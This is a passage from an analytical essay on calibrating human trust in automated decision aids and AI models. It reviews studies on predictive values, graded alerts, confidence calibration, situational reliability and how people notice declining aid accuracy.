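But if all silences look the same and every check takes the same effort, the operator should check either every silence or none, just as the airport officer should with alerts. NPV helps determine which is better, but it is not the share of silences to leave unchecked.

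The best policy in the drone task follows from its scoring system. Students earned up to 10 points per trial for steering and up to 5 for threat detection. Correctly deciding not to report earned all 5 detection points, a correct report earned 5 points minus half a point for every second it took, and a wrong answer earned nothing.

With the less reliable detector, checking the photographs when it was silent could gain a student at most 5 points, and only in the 2 silent trials out of 26 in which it had missed a threat. A check therefore gained less than 0.4 points on average, and less than 0.2 with the more reliable detector. In a pilot study by Du and colleagues, average steering scores fell from 8.8 to 5.1 when participants also had to detect threats. If those participants looked at the photographs in every trial, each look lowered their steering score by about 3.7 points, and by more if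 they looked less often. On these figures, students should never have checked when the detector was silent, so the ideal reliance was 100% with both detectors.

The same reasoning applies to alerts. A check could save up to 5 points if the alert was false, which made it worth at most 2.3 points with the less reliable detector and 1.1 with the more reliable one. Neither is enough to cover a cost of 3.7 points. The ideal compliance was therefore also 100%, instead of the 54% and 78% that Du and colleagues use. (With the less reliable detector, following an alert was only slightly better than ignoring it, and only if the student reported the threat within about a second and a half.)

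A student who followed the detector blindly, reported each alert after one second, and steered as well as the pilot participants did without a second task would have averaged about 12.4 points with the less reliable detector and 13.2 with the more reliable one. No group averaged that much. These estimates are rough because the pilot participants were different people and the analysis included only nine of them.

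The main finding holds under the new standard. The group given predictive values still had the most appropriate reliance, because it was closest to 100% reliance as well as to NPV. The new standard makes the results for alerts look worse, because students in every group checked far more alerts than the scoring system justified. Those who knew the PPV may have checked the most.

### Probability matching

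A target of 92% reliance for an NPV of 92% resembles probability matching, in which people choose an option about as often as it is right, even when they would do better to choose the likelier option every time. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, observed this in 138 students who responded to alarms while doing a demanding manual task. The alarms were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the expected share of true alarms, and the other 10% responded to all of the alarms or none.

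Matching the response rate to the percentage of alarms that are true lowers accuracy when people cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are true and both kinds of error are equally bad, someone who responds to every alarm is right 75% of the time, while someone who responds to a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Judging operators by how closely their behaviour matches a predictive value would therefore give the less accurate person the better score.

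Average response rates can also look like matching when many of the individuals are not matching. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, report the chemical-plant experiments that Schuler describes. In the first experiment, participants could not check alerts but had seen a full table of the alarm system's hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. When PPV was 50% or lower, the average response rates looked almost exactly like matching. But of the 35 people in those groups, 16 ignored more than 90% of alerts, 3 followed nearly all of them, and the other 16 used a mixed strategy.

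The averages in the drone experiment may hide similar differences between students. In the group told the hit and correct rejection rates, average reliance on the less reliable detector was 38%, and the reported standard error implies a standard deviation of about 40 percentage points. With a spread that large, many students must have relied on the detector's silence either almost always or almost never, so the average would describe few of them.

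Participants seem to give all-or-none responses less often when they can check the alarms. Manzey and colleagues cite a review by Bliss in which up to 52% of participants responded this way when they could not verify alarms, compared with at most 12% when they could.

In the second chemical-plant experiment, checking an alert took about eight seconds and always showed whether it was true. Participants whose alerts were false 90% of the time checked nearly all of them, whereas those whose alerts were true 90% of the time followed most without checking. Manzey and colleagues point out that both groups could have been right nine times out of ten without checking, and that the scoring penalised a miss as heavily as acting on a false alarm. Participants apparently found a 10% risk of a miss harder to accept than a 10% risk of acting on a false alarm.

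When PPV was 10%, participants would have earned more by ignoring alerts and spending the time on their other task. Ignoring an alert earned 1.6 points on average, and checking it earned 2, so a check gained 0.4 points. But a check took eight seconds, in which participants could have completed about three quarters of an order in the other task and earned about 1.1 points. Participants did not adopt the best policy even with a complete table of outcomes.

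Telling people which policy to follow might work better than giving them reliability figures. *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* (2016) reports that people matched probabilities for real money even when there was no pattern to exploit, but many of them rated always choosing the likelier option as superior once someone described that strategy. A student told that 92% of silences are correct still has to work out what to do. An instruction such as "do not check during silence" removes that step, but it is good advice only while the costs and predictive values stay the same.

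### When occasional checks make sense

The argument for all-or-none checking holds only if every silence looks the same to the operator. In real work, an operator may know that an area is dangerous or that the camera is dirty, and can check the silences most likely to be wrong. An intermediate rate of checking is then sensible. Students in the drone task had little opportunity to choose silences this way, because they could not see the photographs until they switched displays.

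The drawback of checking also varied with how badly the drones were drifting. Occasional checks would be the best policy if the drawback was sometimes small enough. But the best rate of checking would depend on how often that happened, and there is no reason to expect that rate to be 8% just because the NPV is 92%.

Checks can also reveal that an aid has become less reliable, so an operator has good reason to check some of the cases where the aid gives no alert if a miss would otherwise go unnoticed. The students in the drone experiment did not need to check for this reason, because they found out after every trial whether they had been right.

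Some students told Du and colleagues that steering was boring and that they preferred looking at the photographs. A high score earned them only a chance of a bonus of one to five dollars, so they may have been willing to lose a few points to make the task more interesting. Professional operators have different training and incentives, and might check more or less than the students did.

### Feedback after every trial

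The feedback in the drone experiment also let all three groups discover the predictive values for themselves. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* reports an experiment that shows the likely influence of such feedback. Eighty students used the length of bars on a screen to decide whether products were faulty. Unaided, they had a d' of about 1.8. Half then received an aid with a PPV and NPV of 90% each, and the other half received one with 70% for each. All practised with feedback, but only half of each group continued to receive it afterwards.

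| Aid | d' of the aid alone | Joint d' without feedback | Joint d' with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 2.6 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Worse | 1.05 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Feedback increased both compliance and reliance. With the better aid, it brought the students' performance close to what they could have achieved by following every recommendation. With the worse aid, it did not affect their performance, which was worse than when they had worked alone. Feedback did not change their trust ratings with either aid.

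Continuous feedback can therefore teach people to use a good aid more, even after they have practised with it. In the drone experiment, feedback should have made the three groups more alike, since a student in any group could notice that silence was rarely wrong. This makes the large differences in reliance more impressive. Operators who seldom learn whether an aid was right would have less evidence of their own, so the figures designers give them might matter even more.

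### A stated accuracy for an AI model

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 27 master's students to solve visual puzzles by finding the missing panel of a pattern. The students first answered alone, then saw an AI model's answer and could change their own. The screen showed the AI's overall historical accuracy, about 76%. The students' accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after they saw the AI's answers.

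All the students saw the 76%, so the experiment does not show whether the figure influenced them. But it could mislead them, because it summarised the results of two models. DCNet, a specialised network, had been right 88% of the time on a standard set of puzzles, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older general-purpose language model, had solved 10 of 16 puzzles, or 63%. Each student worked with one model in each half of the experiment, so the figure was too low when they were using DCNet and too high when they were using Claude. A detector's overall success rate can likewise be too low for silences and too high for alerts.

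Students had a decision to make only when the AI disagreed with them, so they also needed to know how often it was right in those cases. Cohen and colleagues analysed 206 trials in which the student's first answer differed from the AI's. Their percentages imply that the AI was right in 108 of these, or 52%. This is much lower than 76%, partly because the researchers favoured difficult puzzles and partly because counting only disagreements excludes every puzzle that both the student and the AI solved.

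Cohen and colleagues note that even with the AI's help, the students remained well below its stated accuracy. Underuse of the AI seems to explain little of this gap. In the 206 disagreements, the students gave 103 correct answers after seeing the AI's answer, and they would have given only five more if they had accepted it every time.

When the AI disagreed with them, the students adopted its answer 82% of the time if they had the least confidence in their own, and 36% of the time if they had the most. Whether this was wise depends on how often the AI was right at each level of the students' confidence, which a single accuracy figure cannot show.

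## Graded alerts and confidence for single cases

PPV averages over a detector's strong and weak alerts, so it gives them all the same probability of being true. For the 50-case detector, this is 54%, whether the evidence barely or far exceeded the threshold. Designers can separate strong alerts from weak ones by giving the detector more than one kind of alert.

### Warnings and cautions

Suppose the drone operator's detector gave a "warning" when its evidence was strong and a "caution" when it was weaker, and its 24 alerts divided as follows.

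| Output | Threat present | No threat | Total | Probability of a threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 9 | 1 | 10 | 90% |
| Caution | 4 | 10 | 14 | 29% |
| Either alert | 13 | 11 | 24 | 54% |
| Silence | 2 | 24 | 26 | 8% |

The 54% is the average of 90% for warnings and 29% for cautions, weighted by the number of each, and it describes neither kind of alert well. The 29% is almost the same as the base rate of 30%, so an operator who hears a caution knows about as much as someone without a detector.

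To produce these levels, the designer adds a second threshold above the first. The detector gives no alert below the lower threshold, a caution between the two, and a warning above the higher one. Its d' and total number of alerts do not change. The binary detector already had the information about strength but discarded it. Alerts that come in levels, each with its own probability of being right, are called graded alerts or likelihood alarms.

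The split in the table is more favourable than signal detection theory would predict. If the two bell curves were 1.5 standard deviations apart, about eight of the ten strongest alerts and about five of the other 14 would be true.

This difference matters to an operator who can check alerts, but only if it changes what the operator should do in some cases. With the earlier penalties of 1 point for a check, 5 for a false report and 10 for a missed threat, the operator should act without checking only if a threat is more than 80% likely. An operator with ungraded alerts should therefore check all 24, losing 24 points. With the levels in the table, the operator should act on the ten warnings, losing 5 points for the false one, and check the 14 cautions, for a total loss of 19. If only eight of the ten warnings were true, acting on them would lose as many points as checking them, so the levels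 would save nothing.

The benefit would be larger in Du and colleagues' drone task, where looking at the photographs lost too many steering points to be worthwhile. An operator who followed every alert would lose 5 points on each of 11 false alarms. One who followed warnings and ignored cautions would have only one false alarm but would miss four more threats, losing 5 points on each. Leaving aside the small penalty for slow reports, this saves 30 points over 50 trials, or 0.6 per trial, which is more than half the gap between the best and worst groups with that detector. The less favourable split would still save 0.4 points per trial. However, ignoring cautions means missing 6 of the 15 threats instead of 2, which is acceptable only because the scoring penalised misses and false alarms equally.

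### A probability for each case

More thresholds would produce more levels, and in the limit every case would have its own score. If the two bell curves have the same spread, the likelihood ratio for a piece of evidence is:

likelihood ratio = e^(d' × m)

Here *m* is how far the evidence lies above the midpoint between the curves, in standard deviations. For the 50-case detector, with a d' of 1.5 and a base rate of 30%, the ratio gives these probabilities.

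| Strength of evidence (*m*) | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a threat |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 (at the threshold) | 0.69 | 23% |
| 0.75 | 3.1 | 57% |
| 1.75 | 13.8 | 86% |

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right, so the system should be right in 80% of the cases it scores at 80%. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, give the example of a model that forecasts a 90% chance of rain when it rains on only 70% of those days. Such a model is overconfident, a well-known problem with modern neural networks.

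An evaluator measures calibration by grouping cases with similar scores and comparing the average score in each group with the share of predictions that were right. The average gap, weighted by group size, is called the expected calibration error. It is unreliable when the groups are small. Nizri and colleagues trained a neural network to forecast rain in Australia and corrected its scores. The correction reduced this error from 8.9 percentage points to 0.8, but the model's accuracy stayed at about 80%. Their method adjusts the scores without reversing the order of any two cases, so it does little to help the model distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

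A calibrated score can also be uninformative. A system that assigned a 30% probability to every one of the 50 cases would be calibrated but useless. Reporting 54% after every alert and 8% after every silence is also calibrated and is more useful, and reporting 90% after warnings and 29% after cautions is better still. If the base rate were 1%, however, fewer than one in five warnings would be true.

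### Graded alerts alongside another task

Graded alerts should help busy operators check doubtful alerts and act on the others. In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) tested this by giving participants a second task and either graded or binary alarms. Some participants could cross-check the alarms and others could not. Participants with graded alarms trusted the system more, complied with more alarms, and did better at both tasks.

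Participants responded better to both binary and graded alarms when they had the option to cross-check them. This option harmed performance on the other task only when the alarms were binary, perhaps because participants had no reason to check one binary alarm rather than another. Participants performed best with graded alarms that they could check.

Several other experiments have found benefits from graded alerts. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) describes two of them. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) used alarms with four levels, from no signal to an urgent alarm, and St. John and Manes (2002) used an aid that ranked possible target locations on five levels. In both studies, people did better with graded cues than with binary ones. Bartlett and McCarley list four more studies with similar results, including Wiczorek and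 Manzey's, and two that found no benefit, including Wickens and Colcombe's work with student pilots. The sonar study by Fletcher and colleagues also found no overall benefit.

Colcombe's dissertation on cockpit traffic alerts, which may overlap with the work with Wickens, describes four experiments in which people did a tracking or memory task while a display warned them of other aircraft. Aids with a lower alert threshold, and so more false alarms, led to larger tracking errors and less accurate memory. Dividing the alerts into levels did not offset this effect.

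One likely reason is that a caution interrupts the operator just as a warning does. In the 50-case example, the second threshold is above the first, so the number of alerts stays at 24. A designer could instead add a caution level below the existing threshold. This would catch some threats the detector now misses, but it would also interrupt the operator more often. The levels might help the operator judge each alert, but not enough to make up for the extra interruptions.

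Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey investigated how many levels are useful by comparing a four-stage system, counting silence as a stage, with a three-stage system and two binary ones. They were concerned that people might treat the two lower stages alike and the two higher stages alike, so that the four-stage system would work like a binary alarm with a high threshold.

There is also a theoretical reason to use few levels. An operator who can only act, check or ignore needs at most three alert levels, provided the boundaries between the levels are in the right places. A fourth could still help operators who have some evidence of their own, since they could weigh the alert level against what they saw.

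A confidence display can also change over time. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, studied an aid that used a neural network to help pilots detect and handle ice on an aircraft in flight. The display showed the aid's continually updated confidence and how it had changed. Pilots' trust was better calibrated with this display than when they had only the aid's overall reliability. The comparison does not show whether the display would have been better than a pair of fixed predictive values.

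### Ratings that made no difference

Bartlett and McCarley studied a simpler situation without a second task. Participants looked at images made of random blue and orange dots and decided which colour was more common. In the cover story, they were geologists sorting samples of a mineral, and the aid had tested each sample's chemistry. The aid's d' was 3, and participants knew that it was right 93% of the time.

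In the first and third experiments, the aid gave an answer with a rating, such as "Orange 2.14". Participants knew that a higher rating meant the aid was more likely to be right. In the second experiment, the aid gave only the answer. Each experiment had 36 participants after exclusions.

| Experiment | What the aid gave | Increase in participants' d' |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answer and rating | 0.48 |
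| 2 | Answer only | 0.55 |
| 3 | Answer and rating, with points for accuracy | 0.58 |

The ratings made no measurable difference. In all three experiments, participants were right about 84% of the time without the aid and about 90% with it. They would have reached 93% by ignoring the images and accepting every answer the aid gave. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, a conference abstract that seems to describe some of the same work, reports that people used the aid much less efficiently than pairs of people use each other's judgements.

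The ratings could have helped people decide when to follow the aid. By the formula above, the aid was 99.8% likely to be right when its rating was 2.14, but only about 65% likely when it was 0.2. Someone who was right 84% of the time alone could have used their own judgment when the rating was below about 0.55 and followed the aid otherwise. Ratings that low would occur in roughly one trial in seven, and the aid was right in only 69% of those trials. This rule would have raised the person's accuracy to about 96%.

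Bartlett and McCarley suggest a similar rule and note that people can often find such shortcuts. They think participants may have ignored the ratings to save effort. But participants didn't know what probabilities the ratings represented, so they would have had to discover the best cut-off themselves. Only about 15 of the 100 aided trials that counted would have had such a low rating, so participants had little opportunity to learn it.

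The results also do not prove that participants ignored the ratings completely. If participants had used all the available information perfectly, the ratings would have raised their d' by only about 0.3 more than the answers alone. The comparison between the first two experiments makes a benefit of that size unlikely but does not rule out a smaller one.

The way the aid presented its ratings may also have made them hard to use. Each rating appeared on its own for one second before the image, so participants had to remember it while they examined the dots.

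### Separate and combined displays

In *Selective Access to Decision Support as a Function of Event Uncertainty*, Ben Yaakov, McCarley and Meyer (2025) tested whether people use graded support better when they see it together with the evidence. Participants classified uncertain stimuli and could request help on each trial. Some displays showed the aid's cue separately from the stimulus, as either a binary answer or a likelihood. Another display combined the likelihood with the stimulus.

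Participants discriminated best with the combined display. When the cue was separate, they did worse with likelihoods than with binary answers, even though the likelihoods contained more information. Ben Yaakov and colleagues attribute this to participants requesting the separate likelihoods less often. They recommend graded cues when a designer can combine them with the evidence, and binary cues otherwise.

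The two likelihood displays gave the same information, so the difference in their results must come from how they presented it. The advantage of the combined likelihoods over the separate binary answers is harder to interpret because those displays differed in both format and detail. A combined binary display would have shown how much of the advantage came from format and how much from detail.

Ben Yaakov and colleagues' results may help explain why Bartlett and McCarley found no benefit from ratings. They do not explain every difference between studies, because several earlier experiments found that graded alarms helped even when they were separate from the evidence. In Wiczorek and Manzey's experiment, for example, a graded alarm could help people decide whether to look at the evidence, which does not require combining the alarm with the evidence.

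A display can also discard some of the detail in a score. Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, asked 104 people to answer ten customer emails by choosing from eight prepared replies. A simulated AI ranked the replies, and participants knew that its first choice was right 80% of the time. For two of the ten emails, the correct reply was ranked second. One group saw a decimal score for each reply, and the other saw a traffic light.

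| Email | Scores of the top two replies | Traffic lights | Correct with scores | Correct with traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixth | 0.50 and 0.24 | Yellow and red | 96% | 84% |
| Ninth | 0.57 and 0.43 | Both yellow | 66% | 88% |

Markus and colleagues suggest that the red light led people to reject the correct reply to the sixth email, while the two yellow lights encouraged them to compare the replies to the ninth. If so, the effect of the traffic light depended on where its thresholds fell. The correct reply to the sixth email scored 0.24, which counted as red, and the correct reply to the ninth scored 0.43, which counted as yellow.

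But two emails are too few to show which display is better, especially since they may have differed in difficulty. The group with decimal scores also did better on the fourth email, by 96% to 80%, a difference Markus and colleagues could not explain. Neither group found the work significantly more demanding than the other did.

### Confidence expressed in words

A designer can also suggest a level of confidence through wording, without giving the operator any more information. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, asked 152 people without medical training to look for cancers in 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained one. A simulated aid displayed "Cancer Present" to some participants and "Cancer Likely" to others. The message appeared for 20 of the mammograms with cancer and 90 of those without, so its PPV was only 18% and neither wording was accurate.

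Participants missed more cancers when the aid did not flag them. This difference was smaller when the aid used "likely" rather than "present", which might suggest that the cautious wording made people depend less on the aid. But participants were better at distinguishing cancers from healthy tissue with the definite wording, and they missed the fewest cancers when the aid displayed "Cancer Present" for suspicious mammograms and nothing for the others. False alarms did not differ significantly between the versions.

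Unexpectedly, participants in one of the two groups with the "likely" wording missed more cancers when the aid flagged them than when it did not. Patterson and Kunar could not explain this result, which may account for some of the apparent advantage of the definite wording. In any case, a word that sounds uncertain cannot replace a graded alert, because it does not help people tell the 20 true messages from the 90 false ones.

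### Do calibrated scores change what people do?

Nizri and colleagues tested whether people act differently when a model's scores are calibrated. In one experiment, 150 people saw rain forecasts and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people acted as loan officers. They judged each application themselves, then revised their judgement after seeing the model's estimate of how likely the borrower was to repay. Each person saw 20 cases and learned the outcome of each.

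Calibration alone barely changed how closely people's ratings followed the model's predictions. The correlation rose very slightly for rain and fell slightly for loans. Trust ratings did not differ significantly either, except that people trusted a system less when outcomes were unrelated to its predictions.

This null result is less surprising given that the original scores were already fairly accurate, with average errors of 8.9 percentage points for rain and 6.4 for loans. Calibration also kept the cases in much the same order, so people who simply responded more strongly to higher scores would have behaved similarly with both versions. A correlation between ratings and predictions also does not show whether people made better decisions. Calibration could matter more to an operator who compares a probability with a definite cut-off, such as the 80% above which acting on an alert is better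 than checking it.

According to prospect theory, a theory of how people judge risks, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low probabilities as higher. Nizri and colleagues therefore also tested making the calibrated scores more extreme, so an 80% probability might appear as 90%. In both experiments, people's ratings followed the predictions significantly more closely with this adjustment than with calibration alone.

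The displayed scores were then no longer calibrated in the usual sense. Nizri and colleagues cite a similar finding by Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) that exaggerating an AI's confidence made people's final decisions more accurate. This could work because people often give good advice too little weight, as they did with the cues in the blurred-digit and dot experiments. But an exaggerated score would mislead anyone who took it literally when deciding whether a check was worthwhile, and could harm people who already follow the advice too readily.

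Even an accurate confidence score may not improve a decision if the person has no information beyond what the machine has. Nizri and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2020) in which confidence scores helped people calibrate their trust but were not enough to improve their joint decisions with the AI. One factor was whether people had knowledge that could make up for the model's errors. For example, a photograph that is too blurred for the detector may also be too blurred for the drone operator. A low score would then correctly identify a doubtful case, but the operator might not be able to resolve it by looking at the same photograph.

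## Reliability that varies by situation and over time

A detector that does well on clear photographs may do badly on blurred ones. Suppose an aid is correct in 95% of easy cases and 45% of hard ones. If one case in ten is hard, its overall success likelihood is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. If half the cases are hard, it is 70%, even though the aid is the same. Both figures are well above its 45% success rate in hard cases.

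An overall predictive value can hide the same kind of difference. Suppose 11 of the 50-case detector's 14 alerts for clear photographs were true, but only 2 of its 10 alerts for blurred ones were. PPV would be 79% for clear photographs and 20% for blurred ones, although it is 54% for all 24 alerts. The detector might be worse at judging blurred photographs, or threats might be rarer in them. Confidence scores for each case would help only if they reflected this difference, but an operator who knows that the drones are flying through fog can allow for the fog whatever the scores are.

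Knowing which cases are hard can save a lot of effort. Suppose an operator loses 10 points for each wrong answer and 2 points for each check, and a check always reveals the correct answer. The table shows how many points the operator would lose in 100 cases.

| Share of hard cases | Overall success likelihood | Never check | Check every case | Check only hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 100 | 200 | 65 |
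| 50% | 70% | 300 | 200 | 125 |

An operator who knew only the overall reliability would never check in the first setting and always check in the second, but would do better in both by checking only the hard cases.

A large language model's high average score can hide inconsistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in sets of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

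Some of that drop is arithmetic, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. Knowing which kind of question the models got wrong is more useful to users, since visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Someone who wants a model to read pictures therefore needs a separate reliability figure for that task.

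### Resolution and specificity of trust

Lee and See use the term "resolution" for how precisely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Resolution is poor when a large difference in capability produces only a small difference in trust. For example, an operator would show poor resolution if they rated their trust in the aid above at 72 out of 100 for easy cases and 68 for hard ones.

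Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. With high functional specificity, a person trusts each function or mode according to its own record. For example, an operator may trust a detector's silences more than its alerts. With high temporal specificity, trust follows momentary changes in capability as well as long-term ones. Lee and See count changes of situation as part of temporal specificity, so an operator who faces a mix of easy and hard cases needs it.

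Trust can be calibrated on average but still lack specificity. For example, an operator in the first setting might treat every answer as 90% likely to be correct.

Lee and See cite studies in which some people's trust changed substantially with the automation's capability and other people's changed little. They also describe a 1993 experiment by Singh and colleagues in which the automation's reliability was constant. People who scored high on a complacency scale, which measures a general tendency to trust automation, detected 53% of its failures, while low scorers detected 19%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the circumstances.

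### Telling operators where an aid is weak

Operators may adjust better if told in advance which situations are difficult for the aid. Masalonis (2003), in *Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability*, tested this with air traffic controllers in a real-time simulation. A tool helped them find aircraft that would come too close to each other. It was very reliable in normal traffic but less so in "free flight" scenarios, in which certain aircraft departed from their flight plans. One group received a little training beforehand, including a warning that the tool would be less reliable in these scenarios.

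The trained controllers trusted the tool less in free flight, as Masalonis had predicted, but their overall performance was no better. They reported more real conflicts and more that did not exist. That could still be an improvement where missing a conflict is much worse than reporting a false one.

The trained controllers also said they were generally more likely to accept the tool's judgements without question, which was usually appropriate. This is compatible with their lower trust in free flight, because a person who knows where a tool is weak has more reason to accept its answers elsewhere. Masalonis found that untrained controllers who trusted the tool more also accepted its judgements more readily, but found no such relationship in the trained group.

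Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour*, found a clearer benefit from telling participants how the automation's reliability depended on context. Participants detected significantly more automation failures when reliability was constant and high, a condition in which people usually detect failures poorly. They seemed to divide their attention more efficiently because they understood the automation better. Du and colleagues, however, cite the pair's 2004 work as showing no clear benefit.

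However, Bagheri and Jamieson compared these participants with people in earlier experiments who had received no information about reliability. Other differences between the experiments may therefore have contributed to the result.

Designers who cannot predict where an aid will fail can instead show how it reached each answer. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports an experiment in which 193 people chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions, and an aid recommended one of them. The aid sometimes overlooked a hazard on a vehicle's route or miscalculated its effect. It was 65% reliable for some participants and 90% for others. These figures count every mission with inaccurate information as a failure, even if the aid recommended the right vehicle, so its recommendations may have been correct more often than the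 figures suggest.

All participants saw the aid's final scores for each vehicle. Some also saw which hazards it had considered and how much it had added or subtracted for each. Participants who did not see this detail rejected more correct advice from the 65% reliable aid than from the 90% reliable aid. The detail eliminated that difference, but it did not stop people from accepting wrong advice from the 90% reliable aid. They may have examined its workings less carefully because they expected it to be right. The aid's reliability differed between groups, so the experiment does not show whether one person would adjust to an aid that was 90% reliable in some situations and 65% in others.

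General warnings seem to have less effect. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 people in the UK to judge an AI model's predictions for 15 pictures of skin lesions. Participants saw two scores for each picture, one for melanoma and one for how familiar this kind of image was to the model. One group learned beforehand that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the model's output. The other groups saw only examples of confident or unconfident predictions, or no examples.

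Knowing about this weakness affected how well people's ratings of individual predictions matched the model's performance, but only on some measures and only compared with the groups that had received less information. It had no reliable effect on scores on a general trust questionnaire. What people learned beforehand explained about 3% of the variation in how well calibrated their trust in individual predictions was, while the set of 15 pictures they saw explained about 31%.

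Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people experience matter more than the information they receive in advance. But the 31% partly reflects their measure of calibration, which was the gap between a person's ratings and the model's performance on that person's pictures. Even if everyone gave a rating of 70, the gap would be zero for a set on which the model was 70% accurate and 20 points for a set on which it was 90% accurate. The set of pictures explained only about 6% of the variation in the ratings themselves.

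Ventura and colleagues also found no evidence that calibration improved with experience, but participants never saw the true diagnoses, so they had little to learn from. The warning was also harder to use than the one Masalonis gave, because it did not indicate which of the 15 predictions to doubt.

### One faulty aid among several

Many systems contain several aids, and an operator may judge them as a group. *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car whose adaptive cruise control fails. A driver with component-specific trust loses trust only in the cruise control, while a driver with system-wide trust also loses trust in the car's other automated functions, which is a case of low functional specificity.

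*Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Keller and Rice, 2009) reports evidence of system-wide trust with only two aids. The 36 participants did a tracking task while monitoring two gauges, each with its own aid, and one aid was more reliable than the other. Participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into one impression of the system's reliability rather than evaluate each aid separately.

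In *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011) tested whether people would trust each aid separately if they knew more about the aids. Participants used four gauges with aids that were 70% or 100% reliable. Information and feedback about the aids improved participants' overall performance, but how often they agreed with each aid still suggested largely system-wide trust.

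In *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013) increased the number of gauges to eight. One aid was 70% reliable and the other seven were perfect, so the average reliability of 96% was not accurate for any of them. The imperfect aid's errors reduced people's compliance with and reliance on the perfect aids, and false alarms reduced both more than misses did.

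Distrusting a whole system after one part fails can be reasonable. If two aids share a sensor or some software, an error by one is evidence that the other may be faulty too. Someone who has just bought a car and doesn't know how its parts are connected may be right to become more cautious about all of them. In the gauge experiments, however, overruling a perfect aid was always wrong.

### How long a decline goes unnoticed

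An aid can also become less reliable during use, for example because its camera gets dirty. Its lifetime average accuracy will barely drop at first. If an aid is correct in 90% of its first 1,000 cases and 80% of the next 100, its average over all 1,100 is still 89%.

*Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed how large a decline in reliability must be for people to notice it. Sixty participants inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an aid that was initially 75% or 90% reliable. They first learned what to expect from the aid in at least 60 training trials. For the next 100 trials, its reliability was either unchanged or 5 or 10 percentage points lower, and participants were not told of any change. They checked the aid's individual outputs and pressed a button if they thought its overall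 reliability had declined.

From these data, Tan and colleagues estimated how far reliability would have to fall for half of participants to report the decline within a given number of trials. For 20 trials, the estimate was about 16 to 18 points, an extrapolation because the largest decline they tested was 10 points. For 100 trials, it was 2.5 points for the aid that started at 75% and 4.6 points for the one that started at 90%.

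Whether people are better at noticing a decline in a mediocre aid also depends on how often they report a decline when none has occurred. The fitted model gives this probability for a typical participant.

| Actual decline | Reported within 100 trials, 75% aid | Reported within 100 trials, 90% aid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

Participants were more likely to report a decline with the 75% aid than with the 90% aid, whether or not one had occurred. They were better at telling a real decline from no decline with the 90% aid. This makes sense statistically, because a 5-point decline raises the 90% aid's expected errors in 100 trials from 10 to 15, a 50% increase. The 75% aid's expected errors rise only from 25 to 30, and its error count also varies more by chance.

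These estimates are probably optimistic for real work, because Tan and colleagues told participants to watch for a decline and had them verify the aid's outputs. An operator who accepts most outputs without checking them will see fewer errors and may take far longer to notice a decline. Tan and colleagues recommend displays that summarise an aid's recent performance, so that people can recognise scattered errors as a trend.

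### How many cases each figure needs

A display of recent performance has its own difficulty, which is that a short period contains few cases. If an aid was correct in 80 of the last 100 cases, its true reliability could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 88%. Any division of the cases, whether by time, by situation or by the detector's output, has the same effect. An approximate margin of error, at the usual 95% confidence level, is:

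margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here *p* is the measured share and *n* is the number of cases used to calculate it. Suppose the 50 cases in the earlier table came from a field trial. The overall success likelihood of 74% uses all 50, so its margin is about 12 percentage points. The PPV of 54% uses only the 24 alerts, so its margin is about 20 points. Halving either margin would require four times as many cases.

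Dividing the alerts by whether the photograph was clear or blurred makes the figures even less certain. The PPV could be anywhere from 52% to 92% for clear photographs, where 11 of 14 alerts were true, and from 6% to 51% for blurred ones, where 2 of 10 were true. These ranges come from Wilson's method, which is more accurate than the simple formula for small samples. The data suggest that alerts from blurred photographs are less trustworthy, but there are too few alerts to estimate the difference precisely.

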